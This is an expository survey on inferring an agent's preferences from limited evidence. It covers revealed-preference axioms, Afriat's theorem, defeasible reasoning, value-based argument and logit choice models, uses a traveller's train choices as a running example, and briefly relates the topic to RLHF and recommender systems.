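# Inferring agents' preferences from partial information: revealed preference and practical reasoning

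## What inferring a preference involves

Inferring a preference means working out how an agent ranks the things it could bring about, from evidence such as its choices, its words and its circumstances. Economists do this with purchases, psychologists with answers to questions, and developers of AI systems with clicks and ratings. The evidence is usually thin. Suppose an observer has twice seen Ana take the train to another city on days when she could have flown. The obvious conclusion is that she prefers the train, but at least three explanations fit what the observer saw:

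- Ana likes trains better than planes.
- Ana would rather have flown, but on both days she believed that the airline had cancelled its flights.
- Ana cares about carbon emissions, and would fly if flying were clean.

Each explanation predicts a train ticket on both days, so the two trips don't help us choose among them. The explanations will predict different choices on the next trip if that trip has the right features.

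| Explanation | The two trips seen | An ordinary flight that Ana knows is running | A clean flight that Ana knows is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes trains | Train | Train | Train |
| Believed the flights cancelled | Train | Plane | Plane |
| Cares about emissions | Train | Train | Plane |

Another ordinary trip would reveal a mistaken belief about cancellations. But to distinguish a love of trains from a concern about emissions, the observer needs to see what the traveler chooses when a low-emission flight is available, which may not happen for a long time.

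People give similar kinds of explanations for someone else's behaviour. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), subjects explained two episodes of an agent choosing where to eat, without knowing the agent's tastes or whether its beliefs were true. They commonly said that the agent preferred one doughnut store to another, did not know a store was open, or wrongly believed a noodle shop was open. Preferences and false beliefs rated above time inconsistency, the tendency to give in to a temptation one had planned to resist. So when lay observers are unsure what an agent knew, they do not treat its choice as plain evidence of what it likes.

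### Outcomes, orderings and numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Ana prefers X to Y". "Ana likes trains" is not a preference in this sense, because it doesn't compare trains with anything. Because the evaluation is Ana's, she can prefer X to Y even when Y would be better for her.

X and Y stand for outcomes, the states of affairs that an agent's action can bring about. It matters how finely the observer describes them. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a house or build one, so "wood" and "bricks" are poor descriptions of what she is comparing. "Train" and "plane" are poor descriptions too. If Ana cares about emissions, those labels make her seem to reverse her preference when clean planes arrive. When the descriptions include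 emissions, her ranking stays the same throughout, with a clean flight first, the train second and an ordinary flight last. Her two trips are evidence only about how she ranks the last two.

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from better to worse according to the agent. Logicians usually define it in terms of weak preference, written $X \succcurlyeq Y$ and read "X is at least as good as Y". The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written $X \succ Y$, if $X \succcurlyeq Y$ holds and $Y \succcurlyeq X$ does not. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them. The ordering is complete if at least one of the two holds for every pair of outcomes, and partial if there is some pair for which neither holds. Most theories also require transitivity, which means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

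A gap in the ordering is different from indifference. If Ana is indifferent between train and plane, a one-euro discount on either should make her prefer it. If she has never managed to rank them, she may still be just as undecided after the discount. Some gaps are harmless. A person choosing among five objects doesn't need to rank the other four if she knows which she likes best. Reflection closes some gaps in one particular way and could close others in any of several ways. A few may never close. For example, someone may be unable to say whether destroying the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

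There is evidence that such gaps are common. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes a study of two programmes for a polluted beach, one cleaning it completely for $750,000 a year and the other partially for $250,000. Of 104 subjects who simply chose, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 subjects supplied the figure that would make two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied a preference for the complete clean-up in only 12% of cases. Both procedures should give the same answer if people consult a ranking they already have. Random variation in people's answers would not explain a shift that psychologists can predict, and Cailloux and Destercke conclude that people have no clear preference between some pairs of options. Their definition is demanding, since it requires a preference to survive irrelevant changes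 in how the options are presented.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a preferred outcome gets a higher number:

$$X \succ Y \text{ if and only if } u(X) > u(Y).$$

Only the order of the numbers matters. Giving the train 2 and the plane 1 describes the same preference as giving them 900 and −4. Earlier economists used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure it accurately and that social scientists should keep to comparisons. To find out how much more Ana likes the train, an observer needs further evidence, typically her choices between gambles.

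A single utility function also hides gaps in Ana's preferences. Any two numbers can be compared, so the function ranks every pair of outcomes, including pairs she has never ranked. If her preferences form only a partial ordering, the formula holds in just one direction, because an outcome she prefers still gets a higher number, but she may have no preference between two outcomes with different numbers.

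### Values and reasons

Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009) discuss a case very like Ana's in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*. Trevor and Katie have to get to a conference in Paris. Trevor argues for the plane because it is quickest, and Katie argues for the train because it is much more pleasant. They share the goal of being in Paris and agree on the facts, but they disagree about how much speed and comfort matter. Speed and comfort are values, which are considerations that an outcome or action can promote or demote. A value ordering ranks values by importance. Katie ranks comfort above speed, and Trevor does the reverse.

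*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses route choice as an example, gives each value $v$ a function $A_v$ that scores every option by how far it promotes or demotes $v$. Each function ranks the options separately. A train can rank above a plane for emissions but below it for speed, so something else must determine which ranking prevails.

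An observer can predict more choices from a value ordering than from a preference ordering over the outcomes seen so far. If the observer knows that Ana puts low emissions above speed, they have some basis for predicting how she would choose between a ferry and a flight. Knowing only that she prefers the train to the plane leaves that choice open. To use the value ordering, however, the observer must also know which options promote which values, and what Ana believes about that.

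A motivating reason is a feature of an option that actually affects the agent's preference for it. In an example from Dietrich and List's *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), someone goes to a café because she craves coffee, so one of her motivating reasons is that the café serves coffee. They contrast this with a normative reason, which bears on what the agent ought to prefer whether or not it moves her. The danger of reckless driving is a normative reason against it even for a driver who does not care. A normative reason for an action may also play no part in the agent's decision to do it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a sugar tax would reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but a corrupt Chancellor introduces it only because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Likewise, Ana may know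 about the train's low emissions but care only about the legroom, so an observer cannot find her motivating reasons by listing the train's advantages.

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, in which an agent weighs the considerations for and against the actions open to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* contrasts it with theoretical reasoning, which on one common reading concerns what is the case. The two differ in how arguments conflict. If one argument concludes that a flight left at noon and another that it did not, at least one is mistaken. Trevor's argument for the plane and Katie's for the train can both be sound, and a traveller who accepts both still has to choose. Ana's question in the station is practical, while the observer's question about her is theoretical, even though it concerns her practical reasoning.

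### Conclusions that new evidence can overturn

The observer first reasons roughly that Ana prefers the train, because she twice took it when a flight was available and people normally take the option they prefer. This inference is defeasible, meaning that present evidence supports its conclusion well but further evidence can overturn it. Much ordinary knowledge rests on inferences of this kind. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* starts from perception, where a person who believes that a wall is grey because it looks grey is justified but could be wrong.

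In a deductively valid argument, by contrast, the premises guarantee the conclusion, and no added premise can undo that. Logicians call this property monotonicity. The inference about Ana is not monotonic. If the observer learned that a friend had wrongly told Ana, before each trip, that the airline had cancelled its flights, the original premises would all still be true: she took the train, a flight was available, and people normally take what they prefer. But they would no longer support the conclusion. The observer could make the argument deductive by adding that Ana knew about the flights and that informed people always take what they prefer, but would then need to establish those premises, and two sightings at a railway station do not establish either.

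The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways for such an inference to fail, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* sets out. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, such as Ana's remark that she would much rather have flown. The observer may then have to reverse the ranking. An undercutting defeater removes the evidence's support for the conclusion without supporting the opposite. The friend's false message is an undercutting defeater because it removes the reason for thinking that Ana prefers trains but gives no reason to think that she prefers planes. The observer should then leave the pair unranked.

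An observer can also handle uncertain conclusions by assigning them probabilities. Suppose the observer starts out 60% confident that Ana likes trains, 10% that she believed the flights were cancelled on both days, and 30% that she cares about emissions. All three explanations predict both train trips with certainty, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, leaves these figures unchanged. If Ana then takes a clean flight, the observer can rule out a simple liking for trains, and the other two explanations rise to 25% and 75%. The observer revises probabilities instead of accepting a conclusion and later retracting it. This method requires starting probabilities and a list of explanations that includes the true one. If Ana took the train because her employer pays only for rail travel, updating could not lead the observer to that explanation, because it isn't on the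 list. A defeasible inference needs only rough generalisations about what is normal and gives the observer something definite to act on, but it doesn't specify how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

### Ways in which evidence is partial

An observer would ideally infer an agent's whole preference ordering by seeing what the agent picks from every menu of options, but may have seen only a few choices. Train, plane and coach give four menus of at least two options, and five options give 26. Ana has faced only one menu, twice. Her second trip is some evidence that her first choice was not a fluke, but it adds no new outcome to the ranking.

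The observer may not know what the agent believed. This matters little when someone picks one of two sweets, but a great deal when she picks a university course, because that choice depends on what she expects each course to lead to.

An observer may be wrong about which options the agent had. The observer might think Katie could have flown when the flight was full. Bench-Capon and Atkinson mention a train strike, during which the argument for taking the train fails however highly the traveller ranks comfort. An observer who had not heard of the strike would see Katie board a plane and infer that she prefers speed. The observer may also miss options, such as a colleague's offer of a lift. People usually rely on a closed-world assumption, a defeasible inference that what they have no record of is absent, as when a traveller who finds no noon flight in the timetable concludes that none exists.

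Finally, values may be unknown or unranked. The observer may not know that emissions matter to Ana, or may know that she cares about speed, comfort and emissions but not in what order. Three values allow six orders. Suppose the plane is faster, the train is more comfortable and cleaner, and Ana chooses by her most important value. Her train trips then rule out the two orders with speed first. Of the remaining four, two put comfort first and two put emissions first, so the observer still cannot tell whether she takes the train because she likes it or because she cares about emissions. Ana may also never have ranked the three values, in which case there is no order yet to discover.

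### Two accounts of the task

On the revealed-preference account, an agent's ranking is what her choices show when she had other options. The best-known early version is the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preference by choice, without referring to mental states. Most economists since then have not gone that far, and use the approach to derive orderings from observed choices and to test whether those choices are consistent. The simplest rule counts X as at least as good as Y if the agent chose X from some set that also contained Y. Given her trips, Ana therefore ranks the train at least as high as the plane, and strictly higher if she never takes the plane when the train is available. The observer can infer this without knowing why she chose as she did. Utility-based methods, including inverse reinforcement learning, extend the idea to behaviour that unfolds over time and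 contains mistakes.

On the practical-reasoning account, an agent ranks options by weighing reasons and values, so an observer has to reconstruct the ranking from those reasons and values. In *Value-Based Arguments in the Dictator Game*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2008) write arguments for action in a fixed form: in circumstances R, perform action A, which results in new circumstances S, which realise goal G, which promotes value V. Ana might argue that because she has a meeting in the other city, she should take the train, which will get her there on time with little harm to the climate. Sixteen critical questions test such an argument, including whether the circumstances are as described and whether another action would realise the same goal. If arguments conflict, her ordering of values then decides between them. Dietrich and List have a related theory, in which preferences depend on the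 agent's motivating reasons and on how she weighs combinations of them. Some defenders of the practical-reasoning account follow the philosopher John Searle in holding that preferences are typically a product of practical reasoning and not an input to it.

The choice between these accounts matters in practice for value learning, in which an AI system learns what people want or value instead of being told explicitly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts their choices, then train the original model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the model directly on the comparisons. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), both methods rest on revealed preference theory, which AI researchers have largely adopted without considering alternatives.

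Recommender systems also infer preferences from behaviour. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report that developers have widely abandoned systems that use people's own ratings, because these are less effective at predicting what users will do. However, predicting people's choices is easier than serving their preferences, and a system can predict well for a long time with the wrong explanation. A booking assistant that had inferred from Ana's two trips that she prefers trains would seem accurate until a clean flight became available. Franklin and colleagues add that recommendations change behaviour, which in turn changes preferences. If the assistant offers Ana only trains, its records will fill with train journeys whichever explanation was true, and after enough of them she may have come to like trains.

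## Recovering an ordering from a limited set of choices

Ana's two train trips show how she ranks a single pair of outcomes. Her shopping could show how she ranks many more, because anyone who buys a basket of goods has passed over every other basket she could have afforded, and an observer who knows the prices can work out which baskets those were. Economists therefore built the theory of revealed preference around purchases, treating every basket within a buyer's budget as one of her options.

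Suppose Ana buys only apples and pears. One week both cost €1 a kilo, so the prices are (1,1), and she buys three kilos of each, the bundle (3,3). Another week apples cost €3 and pears €1, and she buys (1,4). The table gives the cost of both bundles, and of (5,2), which she never bought.

| Bundle | Cost at prices (1,1), when Ana spent €6 | Cost at prices (3,1), when Ana spent €7 |
|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | €6 | €12 |
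| (1,4) | €5 | €7 |
| (5,2) | €7 | €17 |

When Ana bought (3,3), she could have bought (1,4) and had a euro left, so (3,3) is revealed preferred to (1,4). Her purchase of (1,4) does not contradict this, because (3,3) would have cost €12 that week, more than she spent. In both weeks (5,2) would also have cost more than she spent, and she never bought it, so it stays unranked against the other two.

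### Direct and indirect comparisons

Write $x^t$ for the bundle an agent buys at prices $p^t$, and $p^t \cdot y$ for the cost of a bundle $y$ at those prices. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define two relations:

$$x^t \, R \, y \;\text{ if }\; p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot y, \qquad x^t \, P \, y \;\text{ if }\; p^t \cdot x^t > p^t \cdot y.$$

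If $x^t \, R \, y$, the purchase directly reveals that $x^t$ is at least as good as $y$. If $x^t \, P \, y$, it reveals that $x^t$ is strictly better. The strict conclusion requires local non-satiation, the assumption that for any bundle, there is another close to it that the agent would like more. Ana could have bought (1,4) and spent the spare euro on improving it, but she turned down the improved bundle too.

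Leftover money can likewise show that Ana strictly prefers one journey to another. If the train cost €80 and the plane €60, she chose the train over the plane plus €20. Provided she would rather have the €20 than not, she strictly prefers the train to the plane alone. If the fares were equal, she might have been indifferent. The assumption that she values the extra money matters when goods come in whole units, as tickets do. Dziewulski and colleagues report Polisson and Quah's result that a utility maximizer can look inconsistent if every good is indivisible, but not if she can also spend money on a divisible good, even one the observer never sees.

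If $x$ is directly revealed preferred to $y$, and $y$ to $z$, then $x$ is indirectly revealed preferred to $z$, even if the agent never had to choose between $x$ and $z$. This step assumes that her preferences are transitive.

Samuelson's 1938 consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, covers only direct comparisons. If an agent buys $x$ when she could have afforded a different bundle $y$, she must not buy $y$ on another occasion when she could have afforded $x$. Some inconsistent shoppers pass this test. Imagine one who buys a single kilo of fruit each week:

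| Price of apples, pears, plums | Buys a kilo of | Could have afforded a kilo of |
|---|---|---|
| €2, €1, €3 | Apples | Pears |
| €3, €2, €1 | Pears | Plums |
| €1, €3, €2 | Plums | Apples |

No two of these purchases conflict, but together they rank apples above pears, pears above plums and plums above apples. Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap in 1950 with the strong axiom, which forbids cycles of any length among distinct bundles. That turns out slightly too strict, because it excludes an agent who is indifferent between two bundles and buys one of them on one day and the other on the next. The generalized axiom, usually known as GARP, allows ties. It forbids only a cycle that contains a strict comparison:

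$$x^{1} \, R \, x^{2} \, R \cdots R \, x^{K} \quad\text{and}\quad x^{K} \, P \, x^{1}.$$

Ana's fruit purchases satisfy it, but a shopper who buys (1,4) at prices (1,2) and (4,1) at prices (2,1) violates it. Oddly, she buys more of whichever fruit is more expensive. She spends €9 each time, although the other bundle would have cost €6, so each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other.

### Afriat's theorem

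Sydney Afriat proved that any consistent set of purchases can be explained by a sensible utility function. This work first appeared as a discussion paper, *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964), and came out in a journal in 1967.

A preference rationalizes the data if it makes each bundle the agent bought at least as good as everything she could have afforded at the time. Without further conditions this is trivial, since an agent who is indifferent between all bundles could have bought anything. Afriat's theorem therefore rules out total indifference from the start. For any finite set of purchases, four statements are equivalent:

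1. Some locally non-satiated preference rationalizes the data.
2. The data satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers $u^t$ and strictly positive numbers $\lambda^t$, one of each per purchase, such that for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$
$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t \, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the data.

In these inequalities, $u^t$ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion $t$ and $\lambda^t$ is the extra utility of one more euro on that occasion. If the utility function is smooth, its slope at the chosen bundle is $\lambda^t p^t$, because otherwise the agent could do better by moving money from one good to another. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the utility of $x^s$ can exceed $u^t$ by at most $\lambda^t$ times the extra cost of $x^s$, which is the inequality.

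The theorem also shows how to build the function. Call Ana's purchase of (3,3) purchase 1 and her purchase of (1,4) purchase 2. At the first prices (1,4) costs €1 less than (3,3), and at the second prices (3,3) costs €5 more than (1,4), so the inequalities are

$$u^2 \le u^1 - \lambda^1, \qquad u^1 \le u^2 + 5\lambda^2.$$

The values $u^1 = 2$, $u^2 = 1$ and $\lambda^1 = \lambda^2 = 1$ satisfy both. Each purchase then supplies a sloping plane, and utility at any bundle is the height of the lowest plane there. With $a$ kilos of apples and $b$ of pears,

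$$U(a,b) = \min\{\,a+b-4,\; 3a+b-6\,\}.$$

This gives (3,3) a utility of 2 and (1,4) a utility of 1, and in each week, no bundle Ana could afford has a higher utility than the one she bought. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses the theorem to test whether an agent is maximizing utility under a budget, and notes that here too only the order of the numbers matters.

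The construction fails for the inconsistent shopper. Her inequalities are $u^2 \le u^1 - 3\lambda^1$ and $u^1 \le u^2 - 3\lambda^2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -3(\lambda^1 + \lambda^2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive.

Surprisingly, statement 1 implies statement 4. If any locally non-satiated preference explains the purchases, so does a concave one. No finite record of purchases from ordinary budgets can therefore rule out a concave utility. An observer who draws Ana's preferences as smooth, well-behaved curves is assuming that shape rather than inferring it from her purchases.

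*The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) turned the theorem into a working method for testing consistency, recovering preferences and forecasting demand, without assuming a formula for the utility function. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) describes the mechanical steps of the test: list the direct comparisons, run a standard algorithm that adds all the indirect ones, and check that the agent never bought a bundle when a higher-ranked one was strictly cheaper. Alternatively, a linear program can search for the numbers $u^t$ and $\lambda^t$, which also produces a utility function.

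### What a few purchases leave open

The function $U$ above gives (5,2) a utility of 3, higher than either bundle Ana bought. It would be a mistake to conclude that she likes it best. Add one more plane:

$$V(a,b) = \min\{\,a+b-4,\; 3a+b-6,\; 2a+6b-22\,\}.$$

The new function still explains both purchases and still gives (3,3) a utility of 2 and (1,4) a utility of 1, but it ranks (5,2) last, with a utility of 0. Nothing in the data favours $U$ over $V$, so a complete ranking read off a single rationalizing function mostly reflects the observer's choice of function.

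The data support a partial ordering, made up of the comparisons shared by every preference that rationalizes the data. For the bundles an agent has bought, these are exactly the comparisons revealed directly or indirectly. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) states that if the data do not reveal $x$ to be at least as good as $y$, some preference fits all the data and ranks $y$ strictly above $x$.

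A partial ordering still constrains what the agent will do next. Suppose apples rise to €2 while pears stay at €1, and Ana has €9, just enough to buy (3,3) again. She could afford up to four and a half kilos of apples. But buying (4,1), for example, would violate GARP, because (3,3) is affordable now, and she bought (3,3) at the original prices when (4,1) would have cost only €5. The same argument excludes every bundle on the new budget line with more than three kilos of apples. Any amount from none to three kilos remains possible, and her purchase of (1,4) does not narrow that range.

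Crawford and De Rock apply similar reasoning to indifference curves, the lines joining bundles an agent likes equally. The bundles revealed better than a given one bound its curve on one side, and those revealed worse bound it on the other. With a single observation, the bounds can be so far apart that very different curves fit between them, which is why critics say the method constrains preferences too little. More purchases at varied prices and estimates of how spending changes with income bring the bounds closer together.

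Having few observations also makes the consistency test easy to pass. Suppose someone picked a bundle at random along each of Ana's two budget lines. He would violate GARP only if he picked, in each week, a bundle he could have afforded in the other. The chance of that is $\tfrac{1}{12} \times \tfrac{11}{14}$, or about 6.5%. A shopper with no preferences would therefore pass more than nine times in ten, so Ana's clean record is very weak evidence that she has an ordering. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare such a result to a student passing a short multiple-choice exam by guessing.

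Stephen Bronars proposed random choice as the benchmark in 1987, but people who lack consistent preferences don't usually choose at random, and there is no obvious alternative. Gauthier and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming only that a person's purchases change gradually as prices and income change. If the observer samples budgets at random, any rule that fits enough purchases must then be close to the person's actual behaviour, even at prices the observer never saw. A person who departs from rational choice by more than a given amount will therefore fail the test with high probability once the sample is large enough. They derive the required sample size, but it depends on how sharply purchases can respond to prices, which the observer rarely knows. They describe their theorems as mainly existence results.

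### Menus without prices

Most choices are not purchases from a budget. Marcel Richter's *Revealed Preference Theory* (1966) extended the theory to choices from any collection of menus. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (Caradonna and Chambers, 2024) recovers Richter's theorem as a special case. It uses the familiar rule that choosing $x$ when $y$ was on the menu reveals a weak preference for $x$ over $y$, which is strict if the agent did not also choose $y$. A complete and transitive preference that respects these comparisons exists exactly when they contain no cycle with a strict step, which is GARP with menus in place of budgets.

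Without prices, an observer can still infer some unobserved choices by making extra assumptions about the preference. Suppose that adding the same sum of money to two journeys never changes how Ana ranks them. If the observer has seen her choose the train over the plane plus €20, they can infer that she would choose the train plus €50 over the plane plus €70, even though she has never faced that choice. Caradonna and Chambers show how to find every such inference for a wide class of assumptions.

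They also show that an agent's choices can be consistent with some preference but not with any that satisfies a further assumption. In their example, an agent picks a fruit for each day, and $x$ and $y$ are two plans for the days from tomorrow on. She prefers an apple today followed by $x$ to a banana followed by $y$, and a banana followed by $x$ to an apple followed by $y$. But she also prefers cherries followed by $y$ to dragonfruit followed by $x$, and dragonfruit followed by $y$ to cherries followed by $x$. These choices contain no cycle. Suppose, however, that her ranking of $x$ and $y$ stays the same whenever the same fruit precedes both. If she ranked $y$ at least as high as $x$, her choices with apples and bananas would form a cycle. If she ranked $x$ at least as high as $y$, her choices with cherries and dragonfruit would form one. So no preference that satisfies the assumption fits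 her choices, although the observer has never seen her choose directly between $x$ and $y$.

### When more data settle the ordering

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, ask when an experimenter's estimate of a subject's preference will converge on the true one as the subject chooses from more and more pairs. More choices alone are not enough, because choosing one option does not show whether the subject would have been just as happy with the other. Total indifference therefore fits the results however long the experiment runs.

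The main condition is local strictness. Whenever $x$ is at least as good as $y$, there must be alternatives $x'$ very close to $x$ and $y'$ very close to $y$ such that $x'$ is strictly better than $y'$. This excludes total indifference and, more generally, any thick region of ties, where choices would carry no information. The preference need not be transitive, but it must be continuous, so that a strict preference survives small changes in the options. The pairs offered must also eventually come close to every possible pair. Given these and some technical conditions, any sequence of preferences that fits the growing data converges to the true one.

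Local strictness makes sense only where options can vary by small amounts. "Train" and "plane" cannot, so watching Ana choose between them a thousand times would not meet the condition. An observer could meet it by varying fares and journey times, since a train at €61 is close to a train at €60. The fares at which she switched would then show how much more she likes the train, which repeating the same choice could not show.

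In a second model, Chambers and colleagues allow for mistakes. They draw pairs of options at random and let the subject sometimes pick the worse one, provided she picks the better one more often than not. The observer then chooses the preference that is inconsistent with the fewest recorded choices. Under local strictness, this estimate also converges on the subject's true preference, and the observer need not know how often mistakes occur. But Gauthier and colleagues point out that the number of choices required can depend on the preference the observer is trying to find. Convergence is therefore a reason to collect more data, but it does not guarantee that an estimate from the existing data is accurate.

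### Choices that conflict

In 1973, Afriat suggested measuring how inconsistent a set of choices is by shrinking every budget by the same proportion until the strict cycles disappear. The score is the fraction of each budget that remains. The shopper who bought (1,4) and (4,1) spent €9 each time when the other bundle cost €6, so her score is two-thirds. Economists often treat choices with a score close to one as nearly consistent, but two-thirds is too low for that. James Andreoni and John Miller used this measure to study how people divide money with others.

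The two purchases may conflict because she changed her mind. Every method described so far assumes that preferences stay constant between observations. Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) reject this assumption in *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*. They give each ranking a date, and no axiom connects rankings at different dates. The two purchases then no longer conflict, but they can't support a forecast either, since last week's ranking implies nothing about this week's. To predict her choices, an observer has to assume that her preferences are somewhat constant, and a conflict may be a sign that this assumption is false.

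Choices can also violate the weak axiom in different ways. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2024) shows that the axiom ensures both that choices between pairs form a proper ordering and that they predict choices from larger menus, and that either property can fail without the other. In one example, a shopper choosing between pairs of fruits ranks apples first, bananas and kiwis equal, and dates last. This is a proper ordering, but from all four fruits she would take either apples or dates. In another example, a traveller picks Amsterdam over Brussels but is indifferent between Korea and either city. His pairwise choices are therefore not transitive, but they correctly predict that from all three he would take Amsterdam or Korea.

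People can have good reasons to choose differently from a larger menu. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner picks chicken over steak tartare, but switches to the steak when the menu also has frog legs, because a kitchen that offers frog legs is probably a good one. An observer who describes the steak on the first menu as "steak tartare from a kitchen of unknown quality" sees no reversal, because the diner knows more about the steak on the second.

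When redescription does not remove the conflict, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose keeping only the rankings that no choice contradicts. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they say that $x$ is unambiguously chosen over $y$ if the agent never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. The rule applies across presentations as well as menus, so a choice that depends on which option is the default also counts as a contradiction. Schenone's fruit shopper never takes bananas or kiwis when she can have apples, so apples stay above both. Dates are no longer ranked last, because she chooses kiwis over dates when those are the only two fruits but takes dates from a menu of four that includes kiwis. Dates and kiwis therefore become unranked, as do dates and bananas.

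The relation need not be transitive, but it cannot contain a cycle. If $x$ were unambiguously chosen over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$, the agent could not choose anything from a menu of all three. This argument requires the agent's choice from that menu, and Bernheim and Rangel assume that the choice from every finite menu is available. An observer with partial data may have seen only choices from the three pairs, in which case the rule can produce a cycle. If he has never seen $x$ and $y$ on the same menu, each is "never chosen when the other is available", so he must also require that the agent chose $x$ over $y$ at least once. One new choice can also remove any comparison. For example, the rule ranks the train above the plane for Ana only until she first takes a plane on a day when she could have taken the train.

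A more basic difficulty is that an agent may never have noticed $y$. In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay suppose that an agent notices only some of the options on a menu and picks the best of those. Their one restriction on what she notices is that removing an option she overlooked does not change which of the others she notices.

Suppose a booking site lists a train, a plane and a coach, and Ana takes the train. On a day with no coach, she takes the plane. These choices violate the weak axiom, and Bernheim and Rangel's rule would leave train and plane unranked. Masatlioglu and colleagues infer from the same choices that Ana prefers the train to the coach. They reason that if she had overlooked the coach, removing it would not have changed which options she noticed, and she would have taken the train again. She chose differently, so she must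 have noticed the coach and rejected it for the train. Their approach also leaves train and plane unranked, because she may prefer the plane and have missed it in the longer list, or prefer the train and have missed it in the shorter one.

On this account, a preference shows only when removing an unchosen option changes the choice. An agent whose choices never change in this way reveals no preferences, because she may have noticed just one option on each menu. Ana's two original trips would therefore not show even that she ranks the train at least as high as the plane. That is a lot to give up for one assumption, and the assumption can itself fail. The coach's row on the booking site might have pushed the plane off the first screen. Removing the coach could then bring the plane into view even if Ana had never looked at the coach, so a change in her choice would not show that she prefers the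 train to the coach. An observer who knows how the site displays its results can infer her preferences much better than one who has only the list of bookings.

### The inner rational agent

These repairs assume that coherent preferences lie behind inconsistent choices. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden dispute that assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They criticise a common practice in behavioural economics, working out what a person would have chosen without errors of attention, memory or self-control and treating the answer as her true preference. They argue that this pictures a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts what it does. Psychologists have found no such inner agent, and in their view better reasoning need not produce consistent preferences.

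Their argument relies on the example of a cafeteria customer who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. If he had unlimited attention, memory and self-control but were otherwise unchanged, he might still feel drawn to whatever is in front. He has made no error of fact or logic, so an economist who corrects for errors still has no reason to treat either choice as his true preference. People's shifting answers about the polluted beach fit the same pattern.

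Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ within* (2016) that purifying preferences does not require assuming an inner agent. An economist who sets aside a choice because the person had a false belief is making an ordinary judgement about what that person would have chosen if better informed. The economist can then use the corrected preference as evidence of what is good for the person without supposing that it already existed in her head. Bernheim has also argued that his own approach does not presuppose a stable ranking behind people's choices. People may form their judgements on the spot, and the rule of unambiguous choice leaves a pair of options unranked when those judgements vary. He would discard a choice only on evidence that the person misunderstood her options, as when American visitors to London look the wrong way before stepping into the road.

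Bernheim's reply works well for mistakes about facts. If Ana wrongly believed that the airline had cancelled her flight, the observer can set that trip aside without any theory of her inner self. The reply helps less in the cafeteria, where the customer knows exactly what is on the counter. There is no misunderstanding to correct, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves cake and fruit unranked. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden could accept that result, but they object when an economist goes further and claims that the customer really prefers fruit.

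## Estimating utilities from noisy behaviour over time

If Ana takes the train twice and then, at the same fares, takes a plane, no strict preference between the two explains all three trips. An observer using the consistency tests would conclude that she is indifferent or inconsistent, although she may prefer the train and have had an odd day. Probabilistic choice models allow for such exceptions by replacing the rule that an agent always takes the best option with a rule for how much more often she takes a better option than a worse one. A choice that contradicts a preference ordering then makes that ordering less probable but doesn't rule it out.

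### From utilities to choice probabilities

In the most common model, the probability that an agent chooses option $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(u(a)/\sigma)}{\sum_b \exp(u(b)/\sigma)},$$

where $u$ is her utility function, the sum runs over all her options, and $\sigma$ is a noise parameter. Economists call this the logit formula, and machine-learning researchers call it softmax. An agent who follows it is Boltzmann-rational: better options are exponentially more likely, but she sometimes takes a worse one. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero she almost always takes the best option, and as it grows her choices approach coin-flipping.

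With $\sigma = 1$ and two options, Ana's choice probabilities depend only on the gap in utility. If the train's utility exceeds the plane's by 1, she takes the train 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The size of the gap therefore matters here, whereas for the consistent shopper only the order of the utilities did. An observer who sees how often Ana takes the train can estimate how strongly she prefers it, but only relative to the noise, because doubling both the gap and $\sigma$ leaves every probability unchanged. The observer cannot tell a weak preference with little noise from a strong preference with more noise. For this reason, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) fixes the noise at 1 and measures everything else relative to it.

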